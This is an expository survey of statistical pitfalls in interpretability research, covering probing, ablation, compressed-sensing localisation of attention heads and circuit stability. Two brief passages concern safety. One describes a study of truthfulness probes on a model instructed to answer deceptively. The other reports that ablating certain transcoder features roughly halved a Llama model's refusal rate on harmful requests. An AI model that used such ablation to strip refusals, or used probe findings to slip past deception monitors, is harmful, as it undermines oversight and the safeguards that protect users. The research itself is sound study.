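| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks |
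| Coordinates of named places | Pythia-160M | the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random networks |

For the third test, the random networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. These embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered the figure to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. With guessing as the baseline, the later layers would have seemed to add information that was already in the embeddings.

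A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, because the test measures only what training has added beyond what survives a pass through random layers. For parts of speech, much of the information is available from the token embeddings and does survive. Among other controls, shuffling the labels tests for chance associations, and randomly rotating a layer's activations tests whether its individual neurons matter more than arbitrary directions. Gurnee and colleagues made the latter comparison using random mixtures.

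Comparing a trained network with a random one also doesn't identify which selected units are false. Neuron 812 in the trained network has no counterpart in a network with different random weights, so the comparison has to use a summary, such as the accuracy of the best single neuron or the number of units selected at a given FDR. For SAE latents, the comparison also requires training a new SAE on each random network. The paper cites work that found apparently interpretable SAE features in random transformers, so interpretability alone doesn't rule out false selections.

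### The concept for a given neuron

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a bound for the reverse problem, in which the experimenter starts with a neuron and searches a list of concepts for the one that best matches its activations. Suppose there are M candidate concepts and n independent examples, and that the match is the share of examples on which the neuron is on exactly when the concept is present. With probability at least 1 − δ, every observed match is within

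√(log(2M/δ) / (2n))

of its true value. The proof adds up the failure probabilities over all M concepts, as the earlier condition for mean difference did over all p neurons. The chosen concept's true match is therefore at most twice this error below that of the best concept.

For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 2.3 percentage points. Rare concepts need many more examples if the measure is AUC, because the bound then has an additional factor of ρ(1 − ρ) in the denominator, where ρ is the share of examples that contain the concept. A concept present in one example in 1,000 would need about 10 million examples for the same precision.

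The bound guarantees a good match but not the right concept, since several concepts may match almost equally well. Yan and colleagues therefore construct a set of plausible concepts for each neuron. They repeat the search on 100 bootstrap samples and add the resulting concepts to the set, most frequent first, until it accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results. Their guarantee that the set contains the right concept assumes that this concept is among the candidates and matches the neuron better than every other concept by a fixed margin. The proof also treats the bootstrap samples as independent experiments, but they all come from one dataset. If that dataset is misleading, most of the samples will be misleading in the same way.

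The guarantee would not apply directly to an experimenter who searches over both neurons and concepts. Searching 16,384 neurons and 1,000 concepts involves about 16 million comparisons, which roughly doubles the logarithm in the bound and therefore the number of examples needed.

### Stability selection

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, uses repeated sampling to limit the number of false selections. The experimenter draws many random halves of the data, runs the same selection method on each, and keeps the units that appear in at least a share π of the runs, where π is above one half. If the method selects m of the p units per run on average, the expected number of irrelevant units on the final list is at most

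m² / ((2π − 1)p).

For 16,384 neurons, 50 selections per run and π = 0.9, the bound is about 0.19 false selections. Because it limits the number of false selections, it allows short lists that knockoffs cannot return at a 10 per cent target. In the earlier example of one relevant neuron with a gap of 0.1 and 3,000 examples, ranking by mean difference put the right neuron first only about 10 per cent of the time. No neuron would be likely to rank first in 90 per cent of the half-samples, so stability selection with m = 1 would almost always return an empty list.

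The bound's two main assumptions are that the selection method does at least as well as random guessing and that every irrelevant unit is equally likely to be selected. Activations usually violate the second, because an irrelevant unit correlated with relevant ones is much more likely to be selected than an unrelated unit. In the three-unit example, ranking by mean difference would put unit 3 first in nearly every half of a large dataset, so it would pass any threshold. Adding thousands of unrelated neurons to the candidates would lower the calculated bound without making unit 3 any less likely to be selected.

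Shah and Samworth later removed both assumptions by changing what the bound counts. Their version draws pairs of non-overlapping half-samples and limits the number of selected units that have a low probability of selection in a single run, whether or not they are relevant. This protects against units selected by luck, but not against irrelevant units that the method selects consistently.

As with other resampling checks, the halves should consist of whole documents. Each run has only half the labels, so weak units are harder to find than in a single run on the full dataset.

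## Predicting a label and being used by the model

The units that predict a label need not be the ones the network uses, as the earlier five-unit example showed. A network with only two units shows why more labelled examples cannot determine which units the network uses.

Suppose units A and B are both 1 when a text is French and 0 otherwise. The network's output Y copies A, and B has no connection to the output. An experimenter records both units on n texts, along with a human label for French, and tries to work out which unit the network uses.

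A second network could be identical except that Y copies B and A has no connection to the output. On every text, the two networks have the same activations and the same output. Any selection rule therefore gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them. If the two networks are equally likely, no rule can be right more than half the time, however large n is. A single ablation distinguishes the two networks, because setting A to zero changes only the first network's output.

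Occasional disagreement between the units can make the problem worse. Suppose Y copies B, A always matches the label, and B is wrong on 1 per cent of texts. With 500 labelled texts, the chance that B is wrong on at least one is 99.3 per cent. The experimenter then selects A, which is the correct support for the label but has no effect on the output, and adding more labelled texts makes this choice more certain.

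### The model's own output as the response

An experimenter can probe for the model's output instead of the human label. Gurnee and colleagues suggest probing for properties of the output, such as whether the next token is a verb, to find the neurons most involved in particular predictions. This works in the last example because Y follows B even when B is wrong, so a single text on which the units disagree identifies B.

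The result is still a correlation. If A and B always agree, both predict the output perfectly, and the experimenter still cannot tell which one the model uses. The candidates may also leave out what the output depends on. The residual stream carries information past each layer, so the output may depend on something an earlier layer computed. A probe on a later layer then selects the best available substitute, as it does when a dictionary lacks the right feature, even if none of that layer's neurons affects the output.

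The fitted relation describes what the network computes if the candidates cover every route from the text to the output and vary separately across the texts. Even then, the relation holds only for the range of activations that the texts produce, and setting a unit to zero may take its activation outside that range.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode information that cannot help them with their task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They then probed the networks' sentence representations for tense. For one network, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When the network was trained on an equally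 large sample of mixed tenses, the probe was 82.9 per cent accurate. The rules for sorting sentences by tense were imperfect, so a few other tenses probably remained in the past-tense sample, but these could hardly explain such similar results.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When one network started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. A probe can therefore find a property that the network got from its initial word vectors and never needed.

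Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether BERT uses a property by deleting that property from its representations. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until no new classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with about 94 per cent accuracy.

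| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

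BERT's representations clearly encode phrase boundaries, but deleting this information did not harm word prediction. A duplicate elsewhere in the same layer is unlikely to explain this, because the procedure removes the information wherever a linear classifier can find it. Deleting information about grammatical dependencies reduced word-prediction accuracy to 7.1 per cent, but this is weaker evidence that BERT uses them than it seems. The procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage.

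These results are for words that were visible in BERT's input. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and deleting information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Deleting random directions lowered it by less than half a point. Whether a network uses a property can therefore depend on the inputs.

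Probe accuracy can also fail to show where in a network the information matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, which handles both images and text. A probe on all 4,096 dimensions distinguished the study's tasks at every layer, but intervening along the direction under study had its largest effect at layer 5.

### Does a sparse probe's low capacity help?

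A probe with many weights might learn a task itself instead of finding the answer in the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced control tasks, which give each word a random label. The network cannot have encoded these labels, so any success comes from the probe. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones with similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property being probed.

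Gurnee and colleagues reply that sparse probes have too little capacity to learn a feature that the layer does not already represent. A calculation supports this. Suppose that 1,000 words have random labels and that a layer has 16,384 neurons, each randomly on or off for each word. A linear probe on the whole layer can memorise all the labels, but the best single neuron will match only about 56 per cent of them. If one neuron predicts a real label with 95 per cent accuracy, the probe's capacity cannot plausibly explain that accuracy.

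But Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that a low-capacity probe is a more reliable sign that the network uses the feature downstream. The capacity argument does not support this. In the first two-unit network, a probe on B needs only one weight and is always right, yet B has no connection to the output. Similarly, a single neuron could carry tense information from the network's word vectors even if the network never used it.

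### Ablating single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues tested some of their neurons by ablation. They set a neuron to zero on every token and measured the rise in the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent.

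The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. This would make sense if larger models spread the same computation over more neurons, but two models are too few to establish such a pattern. A small average increase in loss can also come from a large effect on a few tokens. If every token had the same initial loss, a 20 per cent rise on one token in a hundred would raise the average by 0.2 per cent. Such a concentrated effect is plausible here because Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons help the model interpret tokens whose meaning depends on context.

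The researchers prompted models to classify people by gender, occupation or whether they were alive, and found that ablating a single neuron for one of these facts hardly changed performance. They offer two explanations. The neuron may respond to a fact that an earlier part of the model has already computed, without contributing to the answer. Or the model may use the neuron, but other neurons can do the same job. Ablating all the relevant neurons together would have little effect in the first case and a large one in the second.

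*The Hydra Effect* (2023) provides evidence that other components can compensate for an ablation. When researchers removed an attention layer from a language model, a later attention layer had a larger effect on the output than before, which partly made up for the loss. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units and so prepares a model to lose components. Because of such compensation, the effect of an ablation can understate what a component normally contributes.

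### Features that affect the probe and features that affect the output

Two studies from 2026 compared the features behind a probe's score with those behind the model's output. In one, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues give the example of a model continuing a report that quotes a toxic message. The model could represent the toxicity and still output a harmless word such as "removed".

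One study traced which features contributed to a toxicity probe's score in Gemma-2-2B and which contributed to the model's next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and didn't change the next token in any test. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time and hardly affected the probe's score.

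The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25 per cent of tests. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them did not even change the probe's score. The study measured only the next token, so features that seem to affect only the probe may influence later text.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked 16,384 SAE latents once by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's, and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to that latent. The top 100 of each ranking shared 12 latents, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Removing latents that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for latents that ranked highly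 only on similarity to the probe and 1 per cent for random latents.

The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half the statements and tested them on the other half. The figures were then 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 per cent, so the probe's latents had an effect even when they ranked low for the model's answer. The probe ranking also ignored how active each latent was, although a latent that is never active cannot affect anything. Choosing latents by their contribution to the probe's score raised the share of changed answers from 6.1 to 17.6 per cent, so part of the apparent gap between probe and model came from a poor measure of what the probe uses.

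### Which failures more samples can cure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation of a network can fail. The table gives an example of each from sparse probing.

| Failure | Example | Effect of more labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the answer varies with the sample or the analysis | an irrelevant neuron ranks first by luck | corrects errors due to a small sample |
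| Misspecification: even the best allowed explanation fits poorly | the experimenter allows eight neurons for a label that depends on a thousand | measures the poor fit more precisely |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | A and B always agree | none |
| Mismatch: the measured quantity is not the one in the claim | the experimenter cites a neuron's accuracy as evidence that the network uses it | measures the wrong quantity more precisely |

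More samples can fix only some kinds of estimation error. They do not fix two other kinds, which are differences between random seeds or settings and a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. Comparisons with random networks can expose many cases where what was measured does not match what is claimed.

The paper considers non-identifiability the deeper problem and describes two sources of it. The first is underspecification, where many predictive models fit the same data. It mainly affects methods such as probing, and restricting the allowed explanations, for instance to sparse ones, can help. The second is overdetermination, where a network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. It mainly affects ablation and other causal methods, and the remedy is to use a wider range of interventions.

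### When several pathways each suffice

Ablation relies on the counterfactual theory of causation. In David Lewis's version, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that this test systematically misses causes that are each sufficient on their own. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the example of Jane and Julie, who both poison Bob. If either dose alone would have killed him, he would still have died if only one of them had poisoned him, so neither dose counts as a cause under this test.

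*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with the same structure. Units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone never changes the output, so ablating one unit at a time suggests that the network uses neither. If the experimenter instead looks for a set of units that reproduces the output when all others are set to zero, then A alone, B alone and the pair all qualify. Preferring the smallest set rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Because A and B have identical roles, no preference that treats them alike can choose between them.

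Forcing units on gives more information. If the input is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1. Only an explanation that includes both units predicts both results. Here the experimenter has the advantage of knowing which interventions to try, which is often not the case in a large network.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found similar ambiguity in networks they had trained rather than designed by hand. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They checked every possible subnetwork and found many that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Networks this small can be searched exhaustively but may not be typical of large ones.

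### What it means for a network to rely on a unit

Which units a network relies on depends on the definition of reliance. The table applies six definitions to three networks. In the first, the output copies A, and B also copies A but is not connected to the output. In the second, the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. The third has the same output rule, but B is a backup that copies the input only when A is 0, so B is always 0 on normal inputs.

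| The network relies on | Only A connected | Either suffices | B as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unit that best predicts the output | A or B, tied | A or B, tied | A |
| any unit whose removal alone changes the output | A | neither | neither |
| the smallest set that reproduces the output alone | A | A or B, tied | A or B, tied |
| any unit that changes the output when forced on | A | A and B | A and B |
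| the smallest group whose joint removal changes the output | A | A and B | A and B |
| the same, but with other units held at their normal values | A | A and B | A |

The last definition follows one version of a theory by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Holding B at its normal value of 0 stops the backup from taking over, so removing A changes the output. The network's backup resembles the compensation described in *The Hydra Effect*. A simple probe finds the unit that normally produces the output in this network, but ablating one unit at a time finds nothing.

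The best definition depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs the smallest group of units that stops it when removed together, which includes the backup. Someone who wants to know how the network normally produces the behaviour might prefer the last definition, which leaves the backup out. A compact model of the behaviour needs only one sufficient unit, but removing that unit from the network may not stop the behaviour.

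To ablate a unit in a real network, an experimenter must also choose a replacement value and a threshold for how large a change counts. Mueller argues that zero is generally a poor replacement unless it is the unit's default value, as it is for SAE latents. The experimenter can instead use the unit's average activation or its activation on a different input. For example, to study whether a model writes "is" or "are" after "The manager", the experimenter can replace the unit's activation with its activation on "The managers".

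The definitions above all refer to the final output, so they can leave out earlier steps in the computation. In Mueller's example, a falling boulder causes a hiker to duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never fallen. Similarly, a unit can have no effect on the output even though it affects a later unit that does.

Mueller found earlier steps of this kind in Pythia-70M by re-examining how it continues numbered lists. A previous analysis had traced the output to a feature for the next item in a sequence but had not shown how the model computed that feature. Mueller used that feature's activation as the response and found earlier features for numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

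Several of these definitions require the experimenter to intervene on more than one unit at once, and even a single layer has too many combinations of units to test them all.

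## Recovering components from designed ablations

An experimenter who cannot ablate every combination of units can instead switch off a random subset in each run and measure how well the network performs a task. A regression across the runs then estimates each unit's contribution. The experimenter chooses the design of this regression by deciding which units are off in each run, whereas in a probing experiment the network and the texts determine how the units vary together.

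### The additive model

Suppose a network has p units and the experimenter runs it with M ablation patterns. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if pattern i ablates unit j, and 0 if it leaves the unit alone. The measured performance is

yᵢ = y₀ + aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₚxₚ + eᵢ,

where y₀ is the performance of the intact network, xⱼ is the change from ablating unit j, and eᵢ is noise. This is the linear model from the earlier theorems, with ablations in place of activations. If only a few of the xⱼ differ from zero, finding them is a support recovery problem.

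If the experimenter ablates each unit independently with probability q, the columns of the design are independent even when the units' activations are highly correlated. The experimenter therefore avoids the larger samples that correlated units require. The irrepresentable condition also holds, unless chance correlations in a small sample violate it. Because the response is the network's own performance, the estimates concern what the network uses, at least under ablation.

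With independent ablations and unlimited data, a unit's regression coefficient equals the average performance with that unit off minus the average with it on, while the other units are ablated at random. This holds even if the effects are not additive. Redundancy is still a problem, because the effects of ablating two units that do the same job are not additive.

### Finding attention heads with 100 patterns

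Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used this design to find the attention heads that models rely on for mathematics, writing code, swearing and rhyming. Compressed sensing recovers a sparse signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. The study covered six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 512 to 1,920 heads.

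The algorithm has four steps.

1. Draw 100 or more ablation patterns, each of which sets the outputs of a small share of the heads to zero.
2. Measure the model's score on the task under each pattern, usually on 100 prompts.
3. Fit a lasso regression of the scores on the patterns.
4. Return the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

Bair and colleagues drew the ablation patterns in two ways. The random design ablates each head independently, and the balanced design ablates every head about equally often. They compared both with one-at-a-time searches on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. The one-pass search ablates each head alone and selects the five whose removal does the most damage. The stepwise search selects the single most damaging head to remove, keeps it ablated, and searches again until it has five. The table gives the drop in task score, in points, after ablating the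 five heads each method selected.

| Task | Stepwise, 5,120 patterns | One pass, 1,024 patterns | Random design | Balanced design | Balanced design, average over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 39.5 (200 patterns) | 48.4 (100 patterns) | 40.6 |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.4 (200 patterns) | 16.0 (200 patterns) | 11.7 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (400 patterns) | 85.4 (200 patterns) | 80.0 |
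| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 28.3 (100 patterns) | 34.5 (100 patterns) | 18.3 |

The balanced design did about as well as the one-pass search on mathematics and code with a fifth of the patterns or fewer, and better on swearing. However, its results seem to come from single runs, and each is higher than the design's average over random seeds. On rhyming, that average is less than half the one-pass search's result.

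The heads matter to the tasks. Ablating the five mathematics heads lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point, and ablating five random heads lowered the mathematics score by 6.0. Earlier work on arithmetic had also identified two of the selected heads, finding that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The selected heads are not enough to do mathematics alone, since the model performed poorly when most other heads were off.

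Recovery of the whole set was much weaker. Bair and colleagues compared the selected heads with those from the one-pass search on mathematics, averaging over three seeds.

| Patterns | Share of the top 2 found | Share of the top 5 found | Share of the top 10 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 200 | 67% | 40% | 27% |
| 300 | 67% | 53% | 27% |

They attribute the low agreement to two heads causing most of the damage, about 35 points, while the others have small effects. The theory predicts this for units with a weak signal. Random sets of five heads changed the mathematics score with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so sets of 20, which is 2 per cent of the heads, would vary by about 12 points if effects added independently. Treating this variation as the noise gives a rough lasso threshold of about 200 patterns for a head with a 28-point effect and about 1,100 for a head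 with a 10-point effect. For the weaker head, the random design would need about as many patterns as there are heads.

### How often to ablate each head

For mathematics on Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 patterns and ablated 2 per cent of the heads in each, so each head was off only twice. If each head's two patterns are otherwise random, about 19 per cent of heads are off in exactly the same two patterns as some other head. A design this small can therefore contain identical columns even though the columns are independent on average, and the regression cannot distinguish the heads that share them, however strong their effects.

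Using 200 patterns at 1 per cent still ablates each head twice but reduces the share of heads with an identical partner to about 5 per cent. Balancing also helps, because if each head were ablated independently with 2 per cent probability, about 13 per cent of them would never be ablated in 100 patterns.

Under exact additivity, the best ablation rate q would be one half, because a column of zeros and ones varies most when it has equal numbers of each. The information in a pattern grows with q(1 − q), so a rate of 2 per cent needs about 13 times as many patterns as a rate of 50 per cent for the same noise. But a language model barely works with half its heads ablated. Bair and colleagues tried rates of up to 10 per cent and settled on 1 to 5 per cent.

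*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a study of how different language models can exchange internal states, reused the method with 200 patterns over 1,152 heads. Each pattern ablated about 5 per cent of the heads, so a typical head was off in ten patterns, and two heads were very unlikely to be off in exactly the same ones. The paper calls the additive model a ranking heuristic and does not assume that heads act independently.

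### When effects do not add up

Bair and colleagues treat interactions between heads as noise and cite the damage from ablating the selected heads as support. That damage shows that the heads matter, but not that their effects are additive. If effects were exactly additive and measured without error, the stepwise and one-pass searches would select the same heads. On swearing, the two searches' results differed by 27.6 points.

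One kind of interaction occurs because the score cannot fall below zero. The study found a few "universal" heads, mostly in the first two layers, whose ablation harms performance on many tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating either of two such heads cut the mathematics score from 78.5 to about 1. Ablating both cannot lower the score by another 77 points, and a pattern that includes either one provides almost no information about the remaining heads. At an ablation rate of 2 per cent, about 4 patterns in 100 include at least one of the two. The researchers left universal heads out of their task-specific lists, but this does not restore the information lost in those patterns.

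Backup units cause the opposite problem. Suppose a network scores 80 when unit A or unit B is on, and 30 when both are off. The score is

y = 80 − 50ab,

where a and b are 1 when the corresponding unit is off. As in the earlier network where either unit sufficed, a one-at-a-time search finds neither. With independent random ablation at rate q, turning A off lowers the score by 50 points only when B happens to be off as well. The regression therefore gives each unit an effect of −50q.

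| Share of units ablated | Estimated effect of each backup unit | Patterns for a 95% chance of ablating both together |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1 point | 7,488 |
| 5% | −2.5 points | 1,197 |
| 10% | −5 points | 299 |
| 50% | −25 points | 11 |

If the network also has an ordinary unit C whose removal always lowers performance by 10 points, the regression ranks C above A and B whenever the ablation rate is below 20 per cent, even though removing A and B together lowers performance by 50 points. With 100 patterns at a 2 per cent ablation rate, the chance that any pattern turns off both A and B is only about 4 per cent. If none does, the data are identical to those from a network in which A and B do nothing.

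The experimenter can add a term for each pair of units. With 1,024 heads there are 523,776 pairs, which only about doubles the logarithm in the sample-size bounds. The larger problem is that a pair's column is 1 in only a fraction q² of the patterns, or one in 2,500 when q is 2 per cent. ProxySPEX, another method based on sparse recovery, does estimate interactions. Bair and colleagues ran it with 500 patterns on the 96 heads of three layers, and ablating the heads it selected reduced the mathematics score by 41.9 points. Their own method searched all 1,024 heads with 300 patterns, and ablating its selection reduced the score by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX's developers had used 5,000 patterns for each group of three layers, so 500 was a small number for a method that estimates interactions.

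### Two budgets

The experimenter has to choose the number of ablation patterns and the number of prompts per pattern. With 100 of each, the model processes 10,000 prompts. With 100 prompts per ablation, it processes 102,400 in the one-pass search and 512,000 in the stepwise search.

These counts leave out the patterns used to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 patterns at rates of 1, 2 and 5 per cent, then keeping the combination whose selected heads do the most damage when ablated. If the experimenter draws new patterns for each combination, this takes 1,800 patterns, more than the 1,024 of the one-pass search. The method still saves patterns for someone who already knows good settings, and the saving grows with the number of heads.

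The two budgets reduce different errors. Let τ² be the variance that comes from the other ablated units, v the variance of the score on a single prompt, and n the number of prompts per pattern. If every pattern uses fresh prompts, the variance of an estimated effect is roughly

(τ² + v/n) / (Mq).

For a fixed total of T = Mn prompts, this equals (nτ² + v)/(qT), which is smallest when n is 1. With τ at 12 points and an accuracy near 75 per cent, replacing 100 patterns of 100 prompts with 1,000 patterns of 10 would reduce the standard error by a factor of about 2.2, and replacing them with 10,000 patterns of one would reduce it by a factor of 2.8. The calculation assumes that changing the pattern adds no overhead. Whether that is true depends on the software.

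If every pattern instead reuses the same 100 prompts, differences in difficulty between prompts affect all patterns alike and largely cancel. But the estimates describe those 100 prompts, and adding patterns does not make the prompts more representative. If losing a head makes the model fail on 30 per cent of all prompts, the model will typically fail on between 21 and 39 of a random 100, and every pattern will reproduce the same sampling error.

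### Separating scores from a threshold

Many methods average each unit's importance score over the prompts and keep every unit whose average exceeds a threshold, rather than fitting a regression. The number of prompts these methods require follows from two inequalities.

1. Suppose that a unit's scores on different prompts are independent and lie in an interval of width R. Hoeffding's inequality states that the average over n prompts differs from its true value by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²/R²).
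2. By the union bound, the probability that this happens to any of p units is at most 2p exp(−2nt²/R²).
3. Suppose that no unit's true average lies within t of the threshold. If every error is at most t, every unit falls on the correct side.

Setting the failure probability to δ gives

n ≥ R² log(2p/δ) / (2t²).

The margin t plays the same role as the minimum signal in the earlier bounds. If a head's score on a prompt is the change in correctness after ablating that head, the score is −1, 0 or 1, so R is 2. For 1,024 heads, a margin of 5 percentage points and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the bound requires about 8,500 prompts for each head. With 100 prompts, it guarantees correct classification only if every head is at least 46 percentage points from the threshold.

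Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for scores that vary as much as their interval permits. If ablating a head changes the answer on only a tenth of the prompts, a calculation based on the variance reduces the required sample size from 8,500 to about 850.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) applies this argument to the features that make a language model refuse harmful requests. It sets t to half the threshold γ and concludes that the selected set approaches the true one as the sample grows. But the proof omits the margin. With errors of up to γ/2, any unit with a true score between γ/2 and 3γ/2 can be wrongly included or excluded. A unit with a true score of exactly γ may be selected or left out at any sample size. The proof also cites a bound on the features' activations as if it were a bound on their scores, but each score is an activation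 multiplied by a gradient.

Liu and colleagues scored transcoder features on 1,429 prompts from three datasets and kept the 1.2 to 1.8 per cent that passed in all three. Setting these features to zero reduced a small Llama model's refusal rate on a fourth dataset from 96.2 to 48.7 per cent, while changing the same number of random features had no systematic effect. The set clearly matters for refusal, but its exact membership is less certain because each feature had to pass on every dataset, and the smallest had only 100 prompts.

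### How stable circuits are

A circuit is a set of units and the connections, or edges, between them that together produce a behaviour. Researchers usually find one by scoring every edge and keeping those with the highest scores. To score an edge, they can replace its signal with the signal it carries on a contrasting prompt and measure the change in output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster method that uses gradients to approximate this change for all edges at once.

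Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits vary with the data. For each task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets and reran the whole search on every one, using a version of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts. The tasks were completing a range of years with a later year, naming the recipient in a sentence about giving, and matching a verb to its subject. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits, with the circuit error in brackets. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

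| Model | Later year | Recipient | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 (11%) | 1.00 (8%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (21%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.66 (80%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (21%) | 0.34 (69%) | 0.69 (75%) |

The average overlap was 0.561, including a perfect score for GPT-2 small on verb agreement, where the circuit was a single edge. The other seven cases averaged 0.50, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about two thirds of their edges.

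Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are harder to identify reliably in larger models. But their Llama circuits for the recipient task disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of inputs, so the low overlap between those circuits may be partly because the search never found a working one.

The average overlap was 0.79 with new datasets from the same generator, higher than with bootstrap samples. This is surprising because two bootstrap samples share many examples. The circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on the recipient task was 15 per cent with new datasets and 66 per cent with bootstrap samples, so the two experiments probably differed in more than the resampling method.

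Some of the variation arises because an edge's effect differs between inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was about half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over more inputs reduces this variation, but slowly. If two edges have independent scores and their true averages differ by 10 per cent, separating them by two standard errors takes about 200 inputs when the standard deviation is half the mean, and about 800 when it equals the mean. Edges near the cut-off may differ by much less than 10 per cent, so small errors can change which ones the search keeps.

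The recovered circuit also depends on the choice of method. For the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one way of averaging and replacing signals gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave 10, with only 3 edges in common, yet their circuit errors were 19 and 20 per cent. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once in GPT-2 small, all 330 searches excluded the same 32,027 of 32,491 edges, but the results varied for many of the other 464. The most frequent edge appeared in 91.5 per cent of the circuits, while about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10 per cent.

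### Better scores and separate templates

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Reporting the overlap reveals instability but doesn't reduce it. They also recommend varying the settings and the strength of the intervention. Other suggestions are to report how often each edge appears instead of a single circuit, and to penalise edges whose scores vary widely.

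Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tried to reduce variance in circuit discovery with better edge scores in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. The earlier method multiplies an edge's total change in activation by its average gradient along the path between two prompts. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change in activation during each step by the gradient at that step, then adds the products. In an example based on theirs, an edge's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, where the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. CEAP recovers the true effect, 2/3. The earlier method gives 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9, so it ranks this edge above one with a true effect of 1.

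For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four subsamples of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across subsamples about as much as the earlier method's or more, but they did not consistently reproduce the models' behaviour better.

Circuits also vary with the prompt template, and better scores do not remove this variation. Prompts such as "The senators near the manager" and "The senators that the manager likes" can activate different circuits for the same task. In GPT-2 small, the templates for verb agreement fell into two groups, with almost no overlap between the circuits of one group and those of the other. In one test, applying a circuit found on one sentence to another made the model favour the wrong verb form.

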